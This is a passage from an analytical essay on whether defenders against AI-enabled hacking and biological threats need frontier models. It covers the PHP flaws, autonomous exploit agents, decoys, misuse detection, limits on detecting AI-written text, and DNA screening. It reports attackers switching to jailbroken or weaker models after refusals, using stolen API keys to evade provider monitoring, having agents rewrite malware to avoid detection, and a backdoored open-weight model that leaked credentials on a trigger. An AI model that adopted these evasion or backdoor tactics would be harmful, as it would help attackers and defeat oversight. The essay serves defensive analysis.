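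Old weaknesses also helped a Chinese-linked group that CrowdStrike caught in October. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group's agents ran mostly on DeepSeek and attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. At a Greek government body, they forged an administrator's credentials with secret keys from 2022 that nobody seemed to have changed since. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* reports CrowdStrike's estimate that the group compromised about 140 of its targets, although the company had confirmed what the intruders did afterwards at only nine.

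Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that another attacker turned to weaker models on rented machines because commercial models refused to carry out the attacks. The attacker still stole data from universities and emergency services.

### The PHP flaws

The two PHP flaws of October 2026 give more support to the case for frontier models. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, and the flaws could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the problem for two years but had not at first considered it a concern.

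The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reporting by WIRED, says some of the underlying issues had seemed too complex to exploit in 2024. Researchers at the security firm Calif built working exploits in early August 2026 with frontier AI tools and their own expertise. Another firm, Wiz, later found the flaws independently using closed models, which Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* identifies as Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The exploits showed that an old problem was urgent, and frontier models made them much easier to build. None of these accounts reports a test of whether an open-weight model could have done the same.

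PHP released the fixes on 21 October, about eleven weeks after Calif had built its exploits. With open-weight models four to seven months behind frontier models, that wait used up between a third and two-thirds of the defenders' lead.

The flaws didn't stay secret until the fix, either. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell*, and Amazon doesn't know how the attackers learned of the flaws. Cloudflare's chief executive reported tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, and millions soon after. Root.cz's Czech report *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* cites a count by the internet-scanning service Censys of more than 34.4 million installations still vulnerable on 23 October.

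At first the known damage was slight. By 24 October the PHP Foundation, which employs the language's maintainers, had seen no successful attack. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that the first confirmed successful attack hit a decoy that a researcher had set up. An attacker needs to know exactly which version and build of PHP a server runs, which makes it harder to attack many servers at once. After the fix came out, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, but they didn't work. A published fix can therefore prompt many attempted attacks without giving most attackers a working exploit.

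### Attacks without a person in charge

In November Google described a system called exploit_agent, which its analysts had found on an exposed server. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the system compares popular web applications before and after a fix, looks for the flaw, then writes and runs an exploit, all without needing anyone's approval. The operator seemed mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and the server also held data stolen from victims.

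The system was connected to several frontier models and some local ones, so the case doesn't show what open-weight models can do alone. Google also found underground shops that sold stolen access to frontier and jailbroken models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. His colleague Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that attackers' wider reach will probably make up for any fall in success rates. An attacker who can try every late-updating website with almost no effort can still succeed even if most attempts fail.

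Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* concludes that people can't keep up with such attacks without AI agents of their own. Google has an interest in saying so, because the piece also promotes a security product built on Gemini and other frontier models.

### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which matched much of the capability Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. The autumn was therefore a partial test of how much harm follows when a restricted capability spreads.

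A few weeks before the October disclosures, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought existing trends would speed up without a sudden jump in danger. He was responding to warnings like the one from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

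On 30 October Lambert was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He said the software industry would be forced to change how it works, which would be expensive and take hard work, and he gave more credit to the safety researchers who had discussed this soberly. But he still distinguished between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down. He also noted that an attacker using Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to set up a malicious website, so finding the exploit was one of several steps.

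Lambert's original claim doesn't follow from a quiet September. Defenders had about four months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 came out. If Mythos had been released with open weights in April, attackers could have used it on software that didn't yet have the fixes defenders made in those months. GLM-5.3 had also been available for only about a month when Lambert wrote, and victims of espionage may take much longer than that to notice an intrusion.

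The October events don't prove Lambert's critics right either, because none of the best-documented cases shows attackers using GLM-5.3. The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model, and researchers had built the first PHP exploits before GLM-5.3 came out. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over, but some of that rise may come from investigators getting better at recognising them. The large number of newly disclosed flaws comes partly from defenders' work, and Lambert takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working.

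The cases show that models behind the frontier were good enough to attack hundreds of organisations at once. Many of the victims had left known security holes open, so their defenders had the information they needed but hadn't acted on it in time.

### Which remedies need a stronger model

Developers can shorten the first part of the patch gap by changing how they publish fixes. Ament and colleagues advise them to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, to move fixes from test versions to users faster, and not to patch several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, whose contributors work in public, and faster releases leave less time to check that an update doesn't break anything.

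A developer could also run the attackers' model on its own fixes before publishing them. If GLM-5.3 can build an exploit from a set of fixes, the developer knows to ship them urgently. At Epoch AI's price of about $1,000 per version, checking a weekly release would cost around $52,000 a year, plus setup. Mozilla could probably afford that more easily than the PHP Foundation, which has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. A model as good as GLM-5.3 is enough for this check unless the attackers have a better private or stolen one.

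Stronger models have more to offer against flaws that attackers use before a fix exists, because a frontier model may let defenders find the flaw first. GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero* cites a finding by the security company VulnCheck that attackers started using about 29% of the flaws known to have been exploited in 2025 on or before the day the flaw became public. Quicker updating could not have stopped the first of those attacks. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025.

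Xiao and colleagues think having fewer flaws in the first place is a more durable solution. Developers can rewrite important components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, or add protections that block a whole class of exploits. A better model might speed up the rewriting, but the protections already exist and any project can adopt them now.

Containment gives more time to those who can't update at once. Cloudflare had firewall rules against the known PHP attacks in place about nine hours before the public announcement, including for non-paying customers. Its firewall also stopped the PaperCut attacker at one target. The UK took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution while staff installed the PHP updates. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the country's National Cyber Security Centre urged others to consider doing the same with any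 system they couldn't fix right away. None of these measures required a better model than the attackers had. However, people lose a service while it is offline, and firewall rules may miss a new form of the attack.

Organisations that patch late often have no quick way to catch up. Hospitals and factories run medical devices and control systems that they can update only at fixed times, or only when the manufacturer supplies new software. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations used versions without active support. For some of these versions, the PHP project published fixes only as code changes that users had to build themselves, and it published no fix for versions 7.3 and earlier. Anyone still running those has to upgrade, which may break an old website, or pay a company that still maintains the old version.

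Of the 440 PaperCut systems in GreyNoise's count, 204 belonged to schools and other educational bodies, which make up much of PaperCut's market. A school without security staff gains little from access to Mythos. It would gain more from software that updates itself, or from a hosted service whose supplier installs fixes for every customer. An AI agent could do some of the testing and installing, but it would have to be reliable and have permission to change the school's systems, and somebody would have to pay for it. Until a school has one of these, each new flaw that a frontier model finds in its software means another update that the school will install late.

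## Does detecting AI misuse take a stronger model than the one misused?

An organisation that installs fixes late needs to notice when somebody breaks in. Detecting misuse of AI usually depends more on what defenders can observe than on whether their model is stronger than the attacker's. A stronger model helps defenders investigate a break-in, and spending more on a weaker one doesn't always produce equally good results.

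Defenders can look for misuse in the records of the company that runs the model, in the network under attack, and in the messages, pictures or recordings the model produces.

### What a model's provider can see

A company that runs a closed model can see what its customers ask and how the model answers. Anthropic checks requests and answers with classifiers, programs that look for signs of harm, and uses other tools to summarise large numbers of conversations so staff can spot patterns. It also follows up information from partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse found through automated checks and its own investigations.

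Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how much investigators can learn from such records. One Russian espionage group used Claude to write malware, run phishing campaigns and sort stolen data. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and saw how it took over WhatsApp accounts and redirected hotel guests' internet traffic. In another case, Anthropic worked out that two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group were computing undergraduates and that one was applying for a job in offensive hacking. A defender watching a single victim's network would probably have learned little of this.

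The hackers in these cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic had stronger models, Fable and Mythos, and found no hacking with them. Still, its access to account records seems to have mattered more than the strength of its models. Even with Mythos, an investigator could hardly have identified the students without those records, which a weaker model could also have helped to search. The report covers only cases that Anthropic detected and thought notable, so it can't show how much misuse the company missed.

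Attackers can hide even from a provider by using other people's accounts. A French-speaking activist used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, to attack political parties and media organisations for a month. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners'. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used another stolen key for about three weeks. A better classifier might tell a thief's requests from the owner's, but the owner can also look for use that nobody in the company can explain.

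Nobody has usage records for an open-weight model that attackers run on their own machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could ban the accounts of people who had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. A stronger model wouldn't let Anthropic see what somebody does with GLM-5.3 at home. Defenders can catch some misuse later without knowing which model was involved, for example when a DNA manufacturer screens its orders.

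Skilled criminals seem to be moving to open models partly for this reason. The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026), mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, and members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied with requests. Forum posts are a rough measure of what criminals do because some criminals have moved to closed channels.

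One reason to want closed models to stay ahead of open ones is that providers can monitor how they are used. While closed models are better, some attackers will accept the risk of using them. One criminal group in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get into a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. If restraint held back closed models while open ones caught up, attackers would have less reason to use a monitored service, and defenders would see less of what attackers do. This loss would not depend on how good the defenders' detection models are, and nobody has measured how large it would be.

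### Investigating a break-in

Defenders can see some of what an intruder does in their network, whichever model the intruder uses. Much security software recognises malware by features it shares with known malware. The Russian group in Anthropic's report had AI agents check whether security products detected its tools and, if so, rewrite the tools until they were no longer detected. Defenders therefore also have to look for suspicious behaviour, such as an account that suddenly copies every mailbox in a company.

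AI attackers still have more trouble with the later steps of a break-in than with the first, which gives defenders more time to notice them. Ensign InfoSecurity, a Singapore security company, tested ten frontier models on a simulated target. All ten broke in, but at least half had trouble consistently stealing login details and moving to other machines, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. That time is getting shorter, however. In September, Palo Alto Networks described an attack in which frontier AI got through a company's network in under ten hours, which it estimated would have taken several people about two weeks.

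*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested how much extra spending helps with attack and with investigation. The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. The investigation test had 31 questions about two attacks on a fictional company, one on its website and one with ransomware. Models had to search the company's security logs for the answers and could also look up some information elsewhere. Each model tried every task three times, in most cases with a limit of $2.10 per attempt.

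The researchers then recalculated each score as if they had stopped every attempt at $0.80. The gain is the difference between the recalculated score and the original.

| Model | Attack score at $0.80 | Gain from spending more | Investigation score at $0.80 | Gain from spending more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 18.8 points | 91.3% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 10.3 points | 73.0% | none |
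| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 2.6 points | 74.1% | 6.9 points |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra computation helps attack more than investigation. The results for Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash fit this, but extra computation helped GPT-5.5 more with investigation. Part of the pattern may come from how close each model already was to a perfect score. Opus 4.8 could have gained at most 8.7 points on investigation, and GPT-5.5 at most 8.5 on attack.

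DeepSeek V4 Flash gives the best evidence for the conclusion, because it had plenty of room to improve on both. In a separate run, the researchers doubled its investigation budget to $4.20 per attempt. It made almost 500 more searches and other tool calls in total, but its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. A message limit cut short 14 of its 93 attempts, which may have lowered the score a little. The paper suggests that once a model has missed the important entry in a log, a larger budget often only leads to more searches in the wrong place.

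Defenders can sometimes make up for a weaker model with more computing power when they search for software flaws, but that didn't work in this investigation test. Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 73.0% with 4,450. Opus also cost less per point, even though DeepSeek charges much less per token.

Some open-weight models came closer. Kimi K3 scored 87.1%, more than GPT-5.5, while GLM-5.2 scored 68.2%. These differences are uncertain because the same model's score could change a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4% at first and 78.8% in a later set of runs, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. The researchers don't know whether the verification caused the drop.

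The questions and their answers had also been public for years. Without the logs, Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from memorized answers. But memorization can't explain all the high scores, since GPT-5.6 Terra earned only 18.4% without the logs and 92.1% with them.

Even a perfect version of this test wouldn't show that defenders need a better model than attackers have. Every model tested gets the same recorded attacks, which don't become stealthier as attackers' models improve. The test also gives the model the information that an attack has taken place and, for 23 of the 31 questions, answers to earlier ones. A real defender first has to notice the attack among everything else on the network.

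Refusals interfered less with investigation than with attack. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 of its attempts at the attack puzzles, but refusals affected five of its 93 investigation attempts. Defenders whose logs contain a lot of working attack code may have more trouble with refusals, as Hugging Face's investigators did.

### Setting traps

A decoy is something that looks valuable to an intruder but that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as a file of fake passwords. If someone tries one of the passwords, it sets off an alarm that doesn't require an AI model.

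AI attackers seem easier to trap than people. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3, summarises a study by the company's researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 21 models 174 examples of what an attacker might find while exploring a target, such as lists of files and replies from web servers. The models marked what they would attack and fell for the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers in an earlier study.

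Even when a model wrote that something might be a trap, it attacked it 73.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion of 98% of the decoys and Llama 4 Maverick of only 10%, yet they attacked similar shares of them, 73% and 68%.

Horizon3 sells security services and wrote the white paper for companies' security chiefs, so it benefits if they find the results exciting. The models were also answering a questionnaire, where marking a trap had no consequences, while a real attacker who sets off an alarm may lose access to the network.

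The study's other results suggest that the models marked more of everything. The models identified 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for people. Decoys reduced people's attacks on real weaknesses by 22% but had no statistically significant effect on the models' attacks on those weaknesses. A company should therefore expect an AI attacker to set off the alarm and also attack the real target.

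Newer models may be getting harder to fool. Decoys fooled Opus 4.6 92% of the time, Opus 4.7 77% and Opus 4.8 73%. The figure also fell from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. All of them did worse than the human testers, but this gap may not last. Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, told The Straits Times that a capable attacker may still recognise a decoy, and advised companies to keep patching and limiting access.

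*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested decoys against AI agents that were attacking web applications. Before the attacks, two agents running Opus 4.8 read each application's code and planned fake pages, fake credentials and hints that led to them. No defending model ran during the attacks. Instead, ordinary software monitored visitors, and if one used a decoy or attacked a spot that the plan had marked as risky, the software sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Planning typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes.

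With Opus 4.8 as the attacker, the decoys reduced successful attacks on the real application from 26 out of 40 to five. Both sides had the same model, so this defence did not need a better one. However, the researchers had developed the decoys using this attacker and these applications, so the decoys would probably work less well elsewhere.

They then used ARTEX, a hacking program that criminals and spies had adopted, with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. It succeeded against 20 of the 40 applications without decoys and none with them, although only 31 of the runs with decoys were valid. On 20 new applications, the decoys cut successes from 15 to none. The attacker's exploit still worked in about half of the runs with decoys, but only on the isolated copy. Roh and colleagues also added stricter routing rules and a model that placed new decoys during the attack. This made no significant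 difference against ARTEX, because the simpler defence had already kept it out of every real application.

Opus 4.8 wrote all these plans, so the experiments don't show how well an open-weight model would plan decoys. The test also made it easy to recognise a returning visitor, whereas an attacker on the open internet could change address and appear to be a new visitor. A request that does its damage before the software recognises the attacker will still reach the real application.

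Decoys can also recover some of the information that defenders lose when attackers avoid monitored services. Symantec set up a fake AI server that appeared to let anyone use its model for free. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that one group sent it the complete instructions for an attacking agent, including descriptions of about 74 tools. The agent was to look for targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software without asking a person for approval. Symantec could read what a provider would normally see only because these attackers wanted somebody else to pay for their computing, so a decoy doesn't work on attackers who use their own machines.

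### Recognising machine-made text

Defenders who receive only a message have much less to go on. Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), proved a limit on how well any detector can tell a model's writing from a person's:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect detector.

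TV, or total variation distance, measures how different the model's writing is from people's. For any set of possible texts, there is some chance that the model writes one of them and some chance that a person does. TV is the largest difference between those two chances across all such sets. It is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do and 1 if the two never produce the same text.

The limit follows from this definition. The texts a detector flags are one such collection, so the share of AI texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Averaging the highest possible catch rate over all false-alarm rates gives the formula. For a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, which is not much better than guessing. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least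 0.55.

A more capable model can bring a detector closer to this limit but not past it. A writing model that imitates people more closely can lower the limit, and even a much stronger detection model can't raise it again. The theorem doesn't give the size of TV for any real model, and today's detectors may still be well below the limit. If they are, better detectors could catch more.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit is less discouraging when a defender has several texts from the same source. Small differences add up, so the total variation distance between collections of texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

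Suppose 60% of a model's messages contain a certain phrase, compared with 40% of people's, and the messages differ in no other way. The TV is 0.2 for one message and about 0.69 for 25 independent messages, which raises the limit on AUROC from 0.68 to about 0.95. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, notes that Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a version of their result for texts that are not independent.

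More text gives the detector more evidence, so an email company that sees thousands of messages from one sender can use this result, but a person who receives one fraudulent email can't. A criminal can make detection harder for the company by sending from many accounts. A small model may be enough to count a telltale phrase.

A provider can also raise the limit by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words that makes the model's writing more distinctive. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that the limit can then be close to 1. But someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out, and rewriting the text may remove it.

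The proof doesn't depend on the content being text, so the same limit applies to deepfake pictures, voices and videos. A deepfake detector that has learned the flaws of existing generators may also fail when a new generator makes different flaws. Defenders can train the detector on fakes from a public generator, but not on fakes from a criminal group's private one until they find some, even if their own generator is better.

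Detecting AI text is also different from detecting misuse, because many honest people use AI to write their emails and many fraudsters write their own. A bank that blocked every AI-written message would annoy a lot of customers and still let some fraud through.

### Ten attacks among ten million events

Most of the events a detector checks are harmless, so even a very accurate detector is hard to use. Suppose a large company records 10 million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and ten of them belong to attacks. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day, on average, it will catch 9.9 of the ten malicious events and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

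Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the company needs more than 200 people working eight hours a day. Catching all ten malicious events instead of 9.9 would hardly change either figure. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million.

A stronger model could help by checking the alarms before a person does. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, the staff would have about 100 false alarms and nine real ones to review. If a better model dismisses 99.9%, only about ten false alarms remain. In the investigation test, Opus 4.8 cost about $0.31 per attempt. At that price, checking 10,000 alarms would cost about $3,100 a day, or $1.1 million a year. Checking all 10 million events would cost about $3.1 million a day, so even a rich company would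 need a cheaper detector to pick out the suspicious ones first.

But a model can't find a difference that the records don't contain. The rule that limits text detection also applies here, so a detector can catch 99% of attacks while flagging only 0.1% of harmless events only if the total variation distance (TV) between malicious and harmless events is at least 0.989. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may leave the same record as the employee who owns it. A frontier model given only that record can't tell which of them logged in, but a much simpler program could if it also had data showing that the employee was on holiday.

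More data can therefore greatly reduce false alarms if it comes from a source that makes different mistakes. Suppose the company has a second detector that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are independent of the first's. If the company acts only when both raise an alarm, it will catch 9.8 of the ten malicious events with about ten false alarms a day. Two copies of the same model reading the same logs would do much worse, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Decoys are a good second source because harmless users seldom touch them, though they miss the intruders who never touch them.

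Provenance, meaning reliable information about where something came from, can sometimes replace the detector's guess. A sender can attach a digital signature that others can check but can't forge without the sender's secret key. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia recommend signatures for AI models, including any open-weight model a defender wants to use. It also reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight Qwen model, which then leaked a project's credentials when a secret trigger appeared. Testing might never reveal such a change, but a signature can show whether the file is the one the developer published.

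A signature doesn't show that the signer is honest, and a thief with the secret key can sign anything. A missing signature is also a poor warning sign while many honest senders don't use one. If half of 10 million harmless messages were unsigned, treating every unsigned message as suspicious would cause 5 million false alarms. Signatures work best where someone can require them. If a bank signs all its messages, its customers' email software can reject any unsigned message sent in the bank's name, whichever model wrote it.

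## Does defence against biological attack depend on frontier AI?

Stronger models could help defenders design vaccines and drugs and recognise dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. But clinical trials, manufacturing, gaps in the rules and shortages of equipment hold back biological defence more than the limits of current models do, and a better model would do little about most of these problems. A lead in AI would help most if defenders used it to prepare before an attack, because a disease may spread faster than anyone can test and make a vaccine.

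### What open models add to the threat

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained it to stop refusing requests and gave it extra practice in biology and web research. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. The modified model was still no better overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged unable to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also added little to what other open models could do.

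Open models have improved greatly since then. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 models on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48% and 61%. A score of 31% would beat the median expert, even though the experts answered questions chosen to suit their fields.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), researcher Steph Guerra says her team found the open-weight models it tested "quite comparable" to frontier models. If that is right, the best closed models may give defenders a smaller lead in biology than the four to seven months they have in hacking.

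Guerra's team also found that the models' safeguards, which are often already weak, are easy and cheap to remove. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. In Reflection AI's comparison, only three of the 13 models refused more than 36% of high-risk biological requests.

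Few developers of open models measure these risks well. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released from 2025 to April 2026 and found that only one met all of the paper's proposed standards.

### From written answers to laboratory work

High scores on written tests don't show that a model can help someone succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

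The study randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading closed models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, or raising it to more than two and a half times that level. The researchers would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

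Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and people with AI got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still named YouTube as their most useful resource.

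AI has helped novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But people don't make full use of what a model can do. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices using AI scored 28% on a test of practical virology, while recent models scored 55% to 61% on their own.

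The models' own mistakes contributed to this gap, so it doesn't show that laboratory skill can only come from practice. According to Homeland Security Newswire, RAND and the nonprofit SecureBio analysed the participants' conversations in Hong's experiment and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, so the 2025 result may no longer hold. No published laboratory trial has repeated the experiment with the models of 2026.

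Reflection AI ran a smaller exercise on paper. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and one person accounted for most of the points. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the exercise is weak evidence for this because it had no group working without AI.

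People with some training may gain more from AI than novices, since they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. They would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. Guerra told Axios in August that AI had not yet crossed the "most dangerous thresholds" in biology (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was more worried. He predicted that within a year there could be a shock in biology like the one Mythos caused in hacking, or even a serious attack (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

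### Checking orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA can stop some attacks before they begin. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that his company and others compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If an order looks dangerous, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it.

Screening DNA orders works less well when AI designs a protein that does the same harm as a known toxin but has a different sequence. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used freely available protein-design software to produce altered versions of 72 harmful proteins on a computer. DNA companies' screening programs missed many of them. The researchers told the programs' developers before publishing. Most of the developers updated their software, which then caught about 97% of the designs most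 likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it isn't known how many would be dangerous.

The repair did not require a frontier language model. The researchers found the weakness with the same kind of specialised software that an attacker could download, and they gained a head start by keeping the details private while others worked on the fix, much as a software company handles a zero-day. This suggests that screening can keep up when defenders and attackers have equally capable tools, as long as defenders test new design tools promptly. A stronger model might still help catch the remaining 3% or judge what an unfamiliar sequence does.

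But more accurate screening software doesn't stop an attacker who finds a company that doesn't screen. Gammack says the system still depends largely on trust, and a company that skips the checks may win the customers that others turn away.

The United States took a step towards closing this gap on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and desktop DNA-making machines from approved suppliers, who must check both the customer and the order, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang [王], 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days.

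Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but pointed out that it covers only federally funded researchers. He also warned that somebody could split an order among suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy doesn't cover machines already in laboratories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was assigned to make the system work but may not get enough money to do so.

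Congress could extend the requirement to everyone. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would make all American DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for such a law. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* also calls on Congress to act.

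An American law would not bind foreign suppliers, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks they might follow it to keep selling to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

Stronger AI could be more useful if the rules start to require more of screening software. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reports that from 13 October an American standard would require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a list. The promised guidance on how to do this had still not appeared by 2 October. Better models might help predict what a sequence does, but suppliers also need somebody to decide how much risk is too much, which a model can't do for them.

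### Noticing an outbreak

If an attacker releases a pathogen, defenders need to notice it while few people are infected. Hospitals usually test patients for diseases they suspect. Sequencing can find an unexpected pathogen, because a machine reads all the genetic material in a sample and software looks for anything unfamiliar.

Sharma and colleagues, in *Threat Net* (2023), estimated how well this would work in hospital emergency departments. They simulated the spread of a new respiratory virus, similar to the one that causes Covid, and a network of hospitals serving 30% of the American population. In the simulation, the network had a 95% chance of detecting the virus by the time ten infected people had come to an emergency department and 79 people had caught it nationwide. They estimated that the network would cost $400 million to $800 million a year.

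A better model could speed up the analysis. If infections double every three and a half days, an alarm that would have come at 79 infections comes at about 65 if it is raised a day earlier, and at 316 if it is raised a week later. A country without such a network loses far more time than a faster model could save, because no model can recognise a virus until someone has taken a sample that contains it.

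Harvard's Belfer Center calls current outbreak detection "too reactive". Testing wastewater can detect infections in people who never see a doctor. But a virus makes up only a tiny share of the genetic material in wastewater, so laboratories must sequence far more material to find it, which costs money. Better software may help distinguish the faint signal from noise.

Specialised AI may be enough for much of the analysis. The start-up Radical Numerics claims its model can identify natural and AI-designed pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire. If the model works, a laboratory could use it without access to a frontier developer's service.

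Investigators would also want to know who was responsible. RAND considers identifying the attacker important for deterring states, because an AI model's refusals are unlikely to stop a government with its own weapons programme. Better AI might help trace a pathogen to its maker, but it might also help the maker disguise where it came from.

### Vaccines and drugs

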